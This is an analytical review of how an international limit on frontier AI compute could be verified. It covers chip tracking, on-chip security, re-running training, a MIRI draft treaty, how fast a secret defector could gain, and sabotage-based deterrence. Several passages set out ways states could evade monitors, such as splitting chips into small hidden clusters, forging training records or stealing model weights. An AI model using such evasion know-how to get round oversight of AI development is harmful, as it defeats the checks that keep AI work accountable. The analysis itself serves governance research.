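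Some critics distrust his motives. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* says that his fears "conveniently crush his competition". The suspicion is reasonable, because a limit on progress tends to protect whoever is ahead, and a large company can afford audits more easily than a small one. Basu reports that a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's share sale set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Anthropic's self-interest cannot explain why the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed the July statement, since their companies would gain nothing from protecting Anthropic's position.

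## How compliance with an AI limit could be checked

Anthropic has said it expects to slow down if its rivals verifiably do the same, but nobody has yet built a system that could verify a slowdown. Daley's test case for such a system is a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China that nobody in either country may start a training run above a set amount of compute without declaring it first and letting monitors watch. Each government would learn what the other is building, but neither would have to limit what it builds, so the rule is less demanding than a pause.

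### Why inspectors would count compute

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons why compute is easier to regulate than data, algorithms or finished models. Large training runs need buildings full of chips and a great deal of electricity, which outsiders can detect. Few companies can make the chips, and a rule can state an amount of compute as a number. A limit on compute also applies before a model exists. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer it to a limit on what models can do, because tests of abilities may miss dangers that nobody thought to look for.

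The EU's AI Act already places extra duties on developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report large training runs. Both relied on the developers' own figures, and neither set up an independent technical check.

A developer with more chips can reach a given limit sooner, but its data centre is harder to hide. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the estimates below in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They measure clusters in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip and assume that the chips run at half their top speed.

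| Chips (H100 equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Probably difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Difficult |

A company with 100,000 chips could exceed this limit in an afternoon, so inspectors who came once a month would learn of a training run only after it had finished. They would need to monitor the largest sites continuously.

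*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' work into four checks: that developers did the work they declared, that this work complied with the rules, that the declared data centres were not used for other large-scale work, and that no large data centre is missing from the declarations. A cheat will look for the weakest check. If inspectors would catch 90 percent of violations at three of them but only 20 percent at the fourth, the cheat faces a 20 percent risk of being caught.

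### Following the chips

The search for hidden data centres can begin at the chip factories, because only a few companies control the supply of AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce those processors, and two or three firms dominate the market for the special memory they use. Inspectors could register each chip as it left the factory and follow it through sales records to a declared data centre. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a register of new chips would gradually come to cover most of those in use.

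This chokepoint has gaps. China is building its own supply chain, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into the country. Even the lower figure would be enough for ten clusters of 10,000 chips.

Response times could also help to prove where a chip is. Servers at known locations would send the chip a coded request and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds would show that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari thinks this needs engineering work but no new research.

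Inspectors can check electricity use without relying on paperwork. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. A site that size needs substations and large power lines, which satellites can photograph, and it gives off heat that infrared cameras can detect. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit every site with unexplained heavy power use and also check that aluminium smelters have not been converted into data centres. Inspectors cannot distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation by power readings alone. Ansari found no published estimate of how often such readings would raise a false alarm.

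### Six ways to learn what the chips did

Inspectors need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four checks alone. If three independent layers each caught half of all violations, together they would catch 88 percent.

| Layer | What it provides | Readiness |
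|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | A signed record of the chip's work | Commercial versions exist, but none is secure enough to rely on against a government |
| Network taps | A copy of the data passing between chips | Designs |
| Outside sensors and re-running | A comparison of declared work with power use and repeated samples | Sensors exist, and the full check is at the research stage |
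| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Could start now |
| Interviews | Answers that inspectors can compare | Could start now |
| National intelligence | Evidence from spies, satellites and intercepted messages | In use |

Features built into the chips would give inspectors the most information. One of them, secure boot, lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could log the chip's work and sign the log with a secret key stored in the chip. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets a developer load an encrypted model and an inspector load an encrypted test onto the same chip. The chip runs a program that both have examined and releases only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software.

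Baker and colleagues expect that a determined attacker could break the current versions, since the chip's owner has unlimited physical access to it. Ansari adds that the versions he reviewed in April 2026 could not yet cover a job spread over many AI chips, and frontier training uses thousands. Existing chips also have counters that record their operations, but engineers designed these for finding faults, and a chip's owner can tamper with them.

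Network taps would let governments check a developer's work without trusting its chips. Chips that train a model together exchange data constantly, and a device on the cables could copy this traffic. A small computing cluster that both governments had inspected and secured would then compare the copy with the work the developer had declared. Some versions could be fitted to existing chips, but the taps and the software to interpret the traffic still have to be built.

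Sensors and re-running training work more like an audit. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals and records the data used between them. Inspectors pick some intervals at random, repeat the training from the saved copy at the start of each and check that the result matches the next copy. If 50 of a record's 1,000 intervals were false, inspectors who repeated 45 intervals chosen at random would have about a 90 percent chance of finding a false one, and would use less than a twentieth of the original computing. Researchers still need reliable ways to recognise records that a developer has forged to pass this check.

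Re-running can check only the work on the list. To find unlisted work, inspectors would estimate from power meters how much computing a site had done and subtract what the developer declared, much as the IAEA balances a plant's plutonium accounts. Measurement error limits this method too. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. If the estimate were accurate only to 5 percent, inspectors could miss 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the European threshold. The limit would therefore have to be well above the margin of error, or inspectors would need other evidence.

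The layers that rely on people require no new technology. An insider exposed Biopreparat when satellites could not, but only after 14 years. Baker and colleagues warn that the value of whistleblower programmes depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Interviews fail if the people questioned lie well. Better lie detectors could help, but governments could abuse them. A country can gather intelligence without anyone's permission, but other countries may be unable to check its claims, as the American claims about Iraq in 2003 showed.

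Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. Power readings, physical inspections and cloud companies' billing records are ready now. Software can also recognise AI training from data on power use and network traffic, and did so with 95 percent accuracy in one test. However, nobody has systematically tested it on operators trying to disguise their work. Secure on-chip counting and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model still need research. A system that would start a training run only after several governments had approved it cryptographically is still just an idea.

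### The draft superintelligence agreement

A November 2025 paper by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) includes a full draft agreement. Members would stop developing more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades, until researchers had solved the main safety problems. This goes much further than requiring members to declare training runs.

The United States and China would form an Executive Council and decide everything by consensus. Other countries could join the agreement, and the council could add members. Taiwan, which makes most AI chips, could accept inspections without joining, as it already does for its nuclear plants. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would coordinate monitoring and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, its head could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would expire after thirty days unless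 the council approved it.

The draft comes with notes that name a precedent for each part:

| Part | What the draft requires | Main precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Members neither build superintelligence nor allow others on their territory to build it | Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Governing council | The United States and China decide by consensus | IAEA Board of Governors |
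| Training limits | No run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and approval for any run above 10²² | 150-kiloton cap on underground tests in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 |
| Chip consolidation | Any cluster above 16 H100 equivalents is in a declared site within 120 days | START's exchange of site locations and separation of missiles from space-launch sites |
| Chip production | Monitoring from the factory onwards, and no sales to non-members | INF factory monitoring, Nuclear Suppliers Group |
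| Chip use | Inspectors, cameras and sensors at declared sites | IAEA surveillance, START's sharing of missile-test data |
| Research limits | A ban or supervision for work on more capable general AI, more efficient training and better AI chips | US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made nuclear weapons research secret by default |
| Checks on researchers | Interviews, employment monitoring and resident auditors | Interviews under the IAEA's Additional Protocol |
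| Suspicious sites | Access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country | Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Disputes | An explanation within five days, then possible sanctions or loss of chips | Articles IX, XII and XIV of the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice and the surrender of large chip clusters | Withdrawal clause of the Chemical Weapons Convention, with 90 days' notice |

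Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Large data centres could stay where they are under their existing owners, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a declared site and use them remotely. Monitoring would start on the first day with clusters above 10,000 chips and take two years to reach the smallest.

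The training limit is strict, since the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, three times what the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous. Developers could keep running existing models but could use no more than 10²³ FLOP to retrain them. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve each training run above 10²² FLOP, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list.

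If a country or company inside or outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. Under the draft, members should not retaliate against such an attack. The draft cites the June 2025 air strikes on Iran as a precedent, but inspectors have been unable to check Iran's enriched uranium since then. An attack on a data centre might likewise leave monitors knowing less about the surviving chips.

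MIRI's draft bases its rule on suspicious sites on the Chemical Weapons Convention but makes inspections easier to block. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. MIRI's draft requires the consensus of a council that would at first have only two members, the United States and China, so each could block an inspection on its own territory, as permanent members of the Security Council can under the Biological Weapons Convention. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let a majority of a 15-member council approve an inspection. That would make inspections more useful, but the United States and China might both refuse to accept them.

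The draft would let military and intelligence data centres admit fewer foreign inspectors and rely more on automated checks. Governments would probably insist on this, but they could also hide a forbidden project most easily in these data centres.

### What a compute limit would miss

Monitoring new chips would not cover those already in use. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration because each country would suspect the other of leaving some chips unregistered. They propose comparing declarations with several years of sales records and offering to buy chips or subsidise their storage. Large clusters should be found quickly, but uncertainty about small ones would last a long time.

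Better algorithms would weaken the limit even if inspectors found every chip. The computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability has fallen each year to about a third of the previous year's level. At that rate, a developer could use 10²² FLOP to match a model that had required 10²⁴ FLOP about four years earlier. Sixteen H100s can perform 10²² FLOP in a week. A single invention can also speed up the decline. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computing needed to a seventh by itself.

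Regulators could lower the limit as algorithms improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel lower it whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less computation than before. But each reduction would bring smaller computers, and more of them, under monitoring, eventually including ordinary consumer machines. The MIRI draft therefore restricts research as well as training.

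Research is harder to monitor because a few people with ordinary computers may be able to do it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical, so governments could plausibly keep track of most of them. But a small group working on a completely different approach to AI might escape notice. The IAEA has a narrower task because it looks for material and equipment and does not have to stop people from developing new ideas.

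Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, by training it further or letting it compute longer before it answers. Scher and colleagues recognised that monitoring how people use models is harder than monitoring training. They wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. By September 2026, Amodei was reporting that AI already did much to speed up work on its successors. Inspectors would now have to watch for AI systems doing forbidden research as well as for new training runs.

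### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that these difficulties make one another worse. A government that fears what monitors might learn will restrict the data it provides, which leaves the other side less certain that the government is complying. Opponents of the agreement use this uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which require more access and so increase the government's fear.

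AI makes this problem worse because software that can find a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from the same records. A series of harmless-looking reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Monitors could combine these reports with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers to estimate when the laboratory's next model will be ready. A government must also consider what future AI might extract from data that monitors store today. A better monitoring system can therefore make it harder to find terms that both sides would accept.

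The technical response is to collect and reveal as little as possible. In the system Baker and colleagues describe, a developer's code and model could enter a secure cluster, but only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail" could leave. One such answer a day for ten years would total fewer than 4,000 yes-or-no answers, far too few to steal a frontier model, which has hundreds of billions of parameters or more. The pattern of answers might still reveal something about the developer's schedule.

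Daley calls his version of this requirement "filterability". The system should separate the finding on compliance from all other information, and the inspected country should be able to check what monitors collected, kept and passed on. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but notes that it does not show this can be done for a whole monitoring system facing a hostile government. Such designs also cannot control what spies learn elsewhere.

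He also proposes that a panel trusted by both sides test possible ways of cheating against agreed assumptions. The panel would publish how uncertain its results were but keep the methods secret. This would make it harder for opponents to raise a new technical objection whenever a deal came close.

The loop is a real danger, but its strength depends on how much inspectors must learn to check the rule. American inspectors in 1989 could identify a Soviet missile by its neutrons because they needed to know only one thing about it. Checking a duty to declare large training runs would also require fairly narrow information, about how much computing took place. The MIRI draft would have inspectors review a developer's code and data, which would expose far more.

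### How long it would take, and the cost

Intelligence agencies could probably locate the largest data centres within days or weeks, and inspectors, interviews and simple power meters could follow soon after. Secure chips would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years for them to spread widely, or about five and a half to eight years in all.

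Scher and colleagues use a figure of two to five years for developing protections against a government that would cheat if it thought it could escape detection. They add one or two years to retrofit existing chips, if inspectors already know where the chips are. Less secure versions might be ready in months. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may spread to more countries over a similar period, which would weaken the chokepoint just as the technology to exploit it became available.

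Cost estimates are few and rough. Ansari reports that setting up and maintaining the servers to check chips' locations would cost less than $1 million over several years. Baker, in his 2023 study of nuclear verification, calculated that direct inspection costs for large-scale AI training would be similar to or lower than those that states accept for nuclear nonproliferation. His estimate leaves out the cost of designing and replacing chips, as well as the work that idle chips would have done. That lost work could be the largest cost of an early agreement, because the MIRI draft would require chips to be switched off if inspectors could not verify their use.

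Baker also found that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. International inspections covered only research reactors at first and later extended to all of a country's nuclear facilities. He recommends starting AI verification the same way, with a limited system that governments could expand quickly if they decided they needed more.

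## How quickly an AI defector would gain

Weak verification may be good enough if a defector would gain slowly from cheating. For a limit on AI, the speed of that gain depends on how fast AI is improving and how much of that pace a defector could sustain with fewer chips and people.

### The speed of AI progress in late 2026

To measure AI progress, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives models the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours.

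METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on internal company data, estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, mostly because AI now helps with the research. The estimate has a wide range of uncertainty, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

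Outsiders cannot fully verify this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Inspectors checking a pause would face the same problem, since the best evidence of how fast a laboratory is progressing may also help its rivals progress faster.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks the finding is bigger than it sounds. She explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). A model's ability depends on both training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that speed-up, or four to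 nine times. Cotra puts the increase at about ten times because easy ideas also run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

The estimate assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, which nobody has established. But if the estimate is even roughly right, a defector with a copy of one of these models would start with much more research labour than its human staff could provide.

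### One month, three months and a year

The IAEA's detection goals for nuclear material are one month, three months and one year, depending on how long a country would need to turn the material into bomb parts. Suppose all AI developers stop except one, and the defector keeps improving at some fraction or multiple of the recent pace. Its time horizon would grow as follows:

| Defector's pace | Doubling time | After 1 month | After 3 months | After 1 year |
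|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the recent pace | 1.8 months | 1.5 times | 3.2 times | 100 times |
| Recent pace | 3.6 months | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 10 times |
| Half the recent pace | 7.2 months | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 3.2 times |
| One tenth of it | 36 months | 1.02 times | 1.06 times | 1.3 times |

If time horizons kept growing at the recent pace, a defector that started at 27 hours would reach about 33 hours after one month, 48 hours after three months and 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, after a year. Monthly checks would catch it before it had gained much, but yearly checks would not. The defector would also keep gaining until governments acted, so if inspectors took two months to notice and governments took four more to respond, its horizon would have grown by a factor of 3.2.

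METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent whichever assumptions the analyst changed. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR has misjudged how long people need for the tasks.

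The value of a tenfold increase is harder to know, because the same multiple can mean quite different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps.

The tasks also favour what AI does best. The research group Epoch AI found recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations AI models designed for them useful. This is a weakness in choosing research directions, a skill that a secret project would badly need.

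*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. For tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time, Naam finds that the extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon is growing more slowly than the extrapolations. If his comparison is sound, a defector would have to wait longer than the table implies before handing whole research projects to AI. Even before then, a model that needs frequent direction can greatly speed up a researcher.

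### How much a secret project could do

A defector that openly took over its country's large data centres might keep up the recent pace of AI progress. A secret project could not, because it would have fewer chips, could not recruit freely, and would have few outside advances to copy during a pause.

The most detailed estimates come from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which describes Plan A, a scenario in which the world delays superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* estimates that a competent Chinese effort that began diverting chips a year before the deal could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100 equivalents. One branch of the scenario assumes a smaller hidden stock of about 500,000 H100 equivalents, when the world has about 200 million and uses around half of them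 for AI research. The secret project would then have about 0.5 percent as much compute as open developers were using for research.

In Cotra's simple model, if AI lets the project's small staff do as much work as all the open developers' researchers did before the pause, and labour and compute matter equally, research would run at the square root of 0.5 percent, or about 7 percent, of the former pace. A year of secret work would then yield what the open developers used to achieve in 26 days. If compute gets only a quarter of the weight because experiments matter less, the pace rises to 27 percent and a year yields about three months' progress. Much of the disagreement about secret projects is about how far clever researchers can get without running large experiments.

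Both figures favour the defector in one respect, because AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a project short of chips would be short of AI labour too. If its labour were also 0.5 percent of what the open developers had, the pace would fall to 0.5 percent.

A small share of the world's chips can still be dangerous. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model. In a month, 500,000 H100s would provide about 360 million chip-hours, enough for roughly 130 such runs. If a dangerous system needed no more compute than that, having 400 times as many chips would not help the rest of the world much.

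The chips would also be difficult to hide. They would draw 350 megawatts, not counting cooling, although newer chips need less power for the same work. A cautious defector might split them among 500 sites of 1,000 chips each, because small clusters are harder to find, but this would make a large training run slower and more awkward.

The AI Futures Project's median does not allow for the chance that somebody discovers the project later. Suppose spies, inspectors and whistleblowers together have a 70 percent chance of finding it in any year. A project that needed three months would then have a 74 percent chance of finishing undetected, compared with 30 percent for one that needed a year and less than 3 percent for one that needed three years. Nobody knows the real rate, and governments missed Biopreparat's true purpose for well over a decade. But any limit that slows a secret project also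 gives others more time to find it.

### Stolen models and a head start

These estimates measure how fast a project would advance from its starting point. Suppose a secret project starts six months behind the frontier and moves at a tenth of the recent pace. It would take five years to reach the level where the others stopped. If it stole the most advanced model on the first day, it would start at that level.

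A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that a thief can copy without removing the original. Even a model with a trillion parameters can fit on a portable drive. The thief would still need chips to run many copies and skill to improve the model, but could use the stolen model to help with both. A pause in training therefore does little to restrain a thief unless developers also protect the models they already have.

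A defector doesn't need to steal a model if its developer has published the weights. If the best downloadable model were three months behind the frontier, anyone could start from there, and nobody could recall the copies. A defector can also copy a model's abilities without its weights by distillation, training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. Yusuf Mahmood, in written testimony to a US congressional committee, cited an OpenAI memo of February 2026 that accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of sophisticated distillation. Defectors could still use this method during a pause that let companies keep selling access to their best models.

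Plan A makes AI research public, so a secret project could use the published algorithms. To compensate, the plan tightly limits new algorithms and lets declared compute grow, because anyone can copy a published method but not a data centre. One objection is that the extra chips are "dry tinder", because governments could quickly turn them to the forbidden research if the agreement collapsed, and everyone would then advance much faster than before the pause.

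The level of AI capability at which a pause begins also matters. Members of the AI Futures Project are much more worried about secret projects if a deal comes after AI has taken over most research. A secret project that stole a model at that point could use it to do most of the research, whereas one that stole a model earlier would still need many human experts.

### Could a small lead become decisive?

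The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let one project dominate the world. One argument holds that a lead of a few months could be enough, because AI that can do AI research speeds up the development of its successors. The leader would speed up before its rivals did, so the same lead in months would become a larger lead in ability. It would then use that ability to gain power, for example by breaking into an enemy's computers or finding its submarines, and use that power to stop anyone from catching up.

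If time horizons double every 3.6 months for everyone, a developer three months ahead always has 1.8 times its rival's time horizon. If each doubling instead takes 20 percent less time than the one before, the leader's time horizon is 3.5 times its rival's after a year and almost nine times after 15 months, even though the rival is still only three months behind. The formula gives an infinite time horizon at 18 months, so the pattern would have to break before then.

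Chips and experiments are the most likely constraints. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether AI progress would keep speeding up with a fixed supply of chips. He thinks the doubling of pace at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims that a lack of compute prevents any large acceleration. But he considers it plausible that a compute shortage will slow progress later, and notes that some better algorithms may emerge only in larger training runs. According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no bottleneck that would soon stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. Power supply is another limit, since power stations take months or years to build and an AI cannot avoid that delay through better design.

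Turning AI capability into military power would take further time. A country might use AI to design a defence against ballistic missiles in a week, but it would then have to build and test the interceptors where satellites could see them. Until it had done so, a rival with hundreds of warheads at sea could still retaliate. A lead in software is more likely to be decisive when the weapon is also software.

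Codebreaking is one example of what a defector could gain. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), an Axios article reposted on LessWrong, reports that at least three AI companies told the US National Security Agency (NSA) they had not cracked modern encryption, but thought they plausibly could if they devoted enough compute to the mathematics. The administration asked them to pause that work, but it is unclear whether all of them did. A government that secretly broke this encryption first could read much of what its rivals wrote. The advantage might be temporary, because the NSA has urged organisations to move to stronger encryption, but any that had not yet moved would be exposed.

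Rivals have often imitated AI breakthroughs within months, and some people expect them to imitate any future breakthrough as quickly. That is a good reason to doubt that a company selling its models could stay far ahead, but it applies less well to a secret defector. Rivals would have no access to the defector's model, so they could not copy it by training on its outputs (distillation). The defector could still use this method to copy the public models of those keeping the agreement.

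### When the winner loses control

The defector might also lose control of what it builds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, a player who races alone scores 4, while mutual restraint gives each player 3. Suppose the racer has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system, the figure Roussel and colleagues use. If it scores that outcome 0, the same as losing the race, racing alone is still worth 3.4. That value falls below 3 only if the racer scores loss of control at about minus 2.7 or worse.

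If the chance of losing control were 30 percent, racing alone would score only 2.8, even with loss of control scored at 0. Restraint would then be better for a side that expected the other to hold back. A secret project might well face a higher risk than an open one, since it could not invite outside evaluators or discuss its difficulties with other researchers.

This ought to discourage a government that believes the danger is real, but not one that thinks the fear is exaggerated or trusts its own engineers to manage the risk. Evidence about loss of control would therefore reduce both the temptation to cheat and the chance of an accident, if both sides accepted it.

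### Restarts and sanctions

The simplest response to a detected defector is to resume AI development. Lifland would have the United States do this if China kept racing, while also looking for ways to slow China down. The honest side gives up nothing by threatening to restart, and the threat removes much of the reward for cheating if that side can restart quickly.

The United States needed about seven months to resume atmospheric nuclear tests after the pause of 1958 to 1961. In that time, an AI defector moving at the recent pace could increase its time horizon almost fourfold. To be able to resume faster, the side honoring the pause could keep its chips running and its teams together, but its rival would then have reason to fear that it was about to cheat. A compromise would be to keep the teams on safety research and use the chips only to run existing models, under inspection. If the technology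 is as dangerous as advocates of a pause believe, resuming development would also add a second dangerous project to the first.

Sanctions would usually come too late. The Security Council took more than 13 years to impose its first sanctions over North Korea's nuclear programme. A ban on selling chips to the violator could start sooner, but the violator would keep the chips it already had, and smugglers would weaken the ban. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concludes that smuggling has probably significantly undermined American export controls on China. Even an imperfect ban could help against a project that needs several more years and a steady supply of new chips, but it could do little against one a few months from success.

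### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, makes the best-known case for a faster response. It argues that any great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival build an AI that could dominate it. Because each side knows this, neither should expect a bid for dominance to succeed. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

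Sabotage would begin with spying on the rival's project. Insiders or hackers could then quietly corrupt its training data or degrade its models. If that failed, a state could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. The three men thought bombing would probably be unnecessary. To keep the threat from starting a war, they wanted governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, to build data centres away from cities, and to let rivals see more of what went on inside them.

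The proposal is attractive because it requires no treaty and lets a state act on intelligence that it could never show to an inspectorate. Sabotage can also work in days, which matters when a defector gains an advantage in months.

Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, whereas a state practising Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would have to strike first, based on a judgement about what a rival's computers were about to produce. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments could miss a real breakthrough, which would let the defector win, or mistake ordinary work for one, which could start a needless war. David Abecassis of MIRI argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the threshold for striking is too vague and comes too late. If a state waits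 until AI is improving itself, it may have too little time left to act. He would set clearer limits much earlier.

It is also uncertain how much an attack would achieve. Bombs can destroy a data centre, but not every copy of a model, and the rival could resume elsewhere if it had spare chips. A few months' delay might still give the attacker enough time to restart its own work. But the large, visible sites that are easiest to attack are also the ones inspectors would find first. A state would have few identifiable targets if the project were scattered over hundreds of unknown buildings.

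*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, responds to critics of MAIM. Part of the case for MAIM is that AI companies guard their secrets poorly, so foreign intelligence agencies can learn a good deal about their work. This is a fair point about companies with thousands of employees, but a military project with a few hundred carefully chosen staff would be harder to penetrate. Companies are also under pressure to improve their security, partly to prevent the theft of their models. Better security would let rivals see less of the companies' work, making those rivals less confident about holding back.

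Plan A builds a version of the threat into the agreement through "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's chips if the deal broke down. This makes more sense than relying on sabotage alone, since inspectors would tell both sides where most of the chips were and how they were being used. It would also require each government to leave some of its most valuable industry exposed to an enemy. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. A government that buried or fortified its data centres would protect them from such attacks, but it would also weaken the deterrent and give its rival reason to wonder what it was planning.

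## What carries over from the precedents and what does not

Frontier AI resembles nuclear technology in some ways and biology in others.

| | Nuclear weapons | Biology | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishability | High for missile silos and test explosions, low for enrichment plants | Low: a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant | Low between civilian and military uses, better for very large training runs |
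| Scarce inputs | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Few, though suppliers can screen orders for synthetic DNA | Advanced chips, from very few makers |
| Capable actors | Nine countries with bombs, about two dozen more that could build one | Many governments, companies and universities, but nobody yet for mirror life | A handful of companies |
| Civilian and commercial value | Modest, mainly nuclear power | High for biotechnology, almost none for germ weapons or mirror life | Very high across the economy |
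| Means of detection | Satellites, seismic stations, inspectors | Mainly defectors and paperwork | Satellites and power use for large sites, with most other checks not ready |
| Penalty for violation | Sanctions or air strikes, often late or uneven | Loss of research funding, but almost nothing for governments | None for breaking a promise to slow down |
| How long restraint lasted | Test pause: almost 3 years. Missile limits: 1972 to 2026. Non-Proliferation Treaty: since 1970 | Recombinant DNA pause: 7 months. Weapons ban: since 1975, with 17 years of cheating by Moscow | No industry-wide pause so far, only one company's six-week delay |

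Nuclear restraint lasted longest where rivals could see the weapons from outside or control a rare material. The ban on biological weapons has lasted despite very weak means of detection because most governments placed little value on the weapons, though the Soviet Union did value them and cheated. Like nuclear weapons, AI depends on a scarce input and has few capable developers. But AI development is also hard to detect and has very high commercial value, and none of the lasting restraints applied to a technology with both features.

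### What researchers have learned from the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history or theory to draw lessons for AI. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for works in English and excluded any that did not engage closely with a nuclear case or theory, or that made no recommendation about AI.

Hatz argues that most of the uses she found for the nuclear comparison do not depend on AI and nuclear weapons being similar, in response to critics who often say the two are too different to compare. Writers borrow concepts from nuclear strategy, look for nuclear policies that would fail if governments copied them for AI, or cite the bold proposals of the 1940s to argue that bold proposals deserve consideration now. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work is included in her review, points out that Soviet spies penetrated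 even the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the bomb. He concludes that AI companies cannot leave safety research until just before they build very powerful systems, because secrecy would not hold rivals back for long enough. That lesson holds even though AI models are very different from bombs. However, the review cannot settle whether the comparison is sound, because its criteria favoured people who had found it useful.

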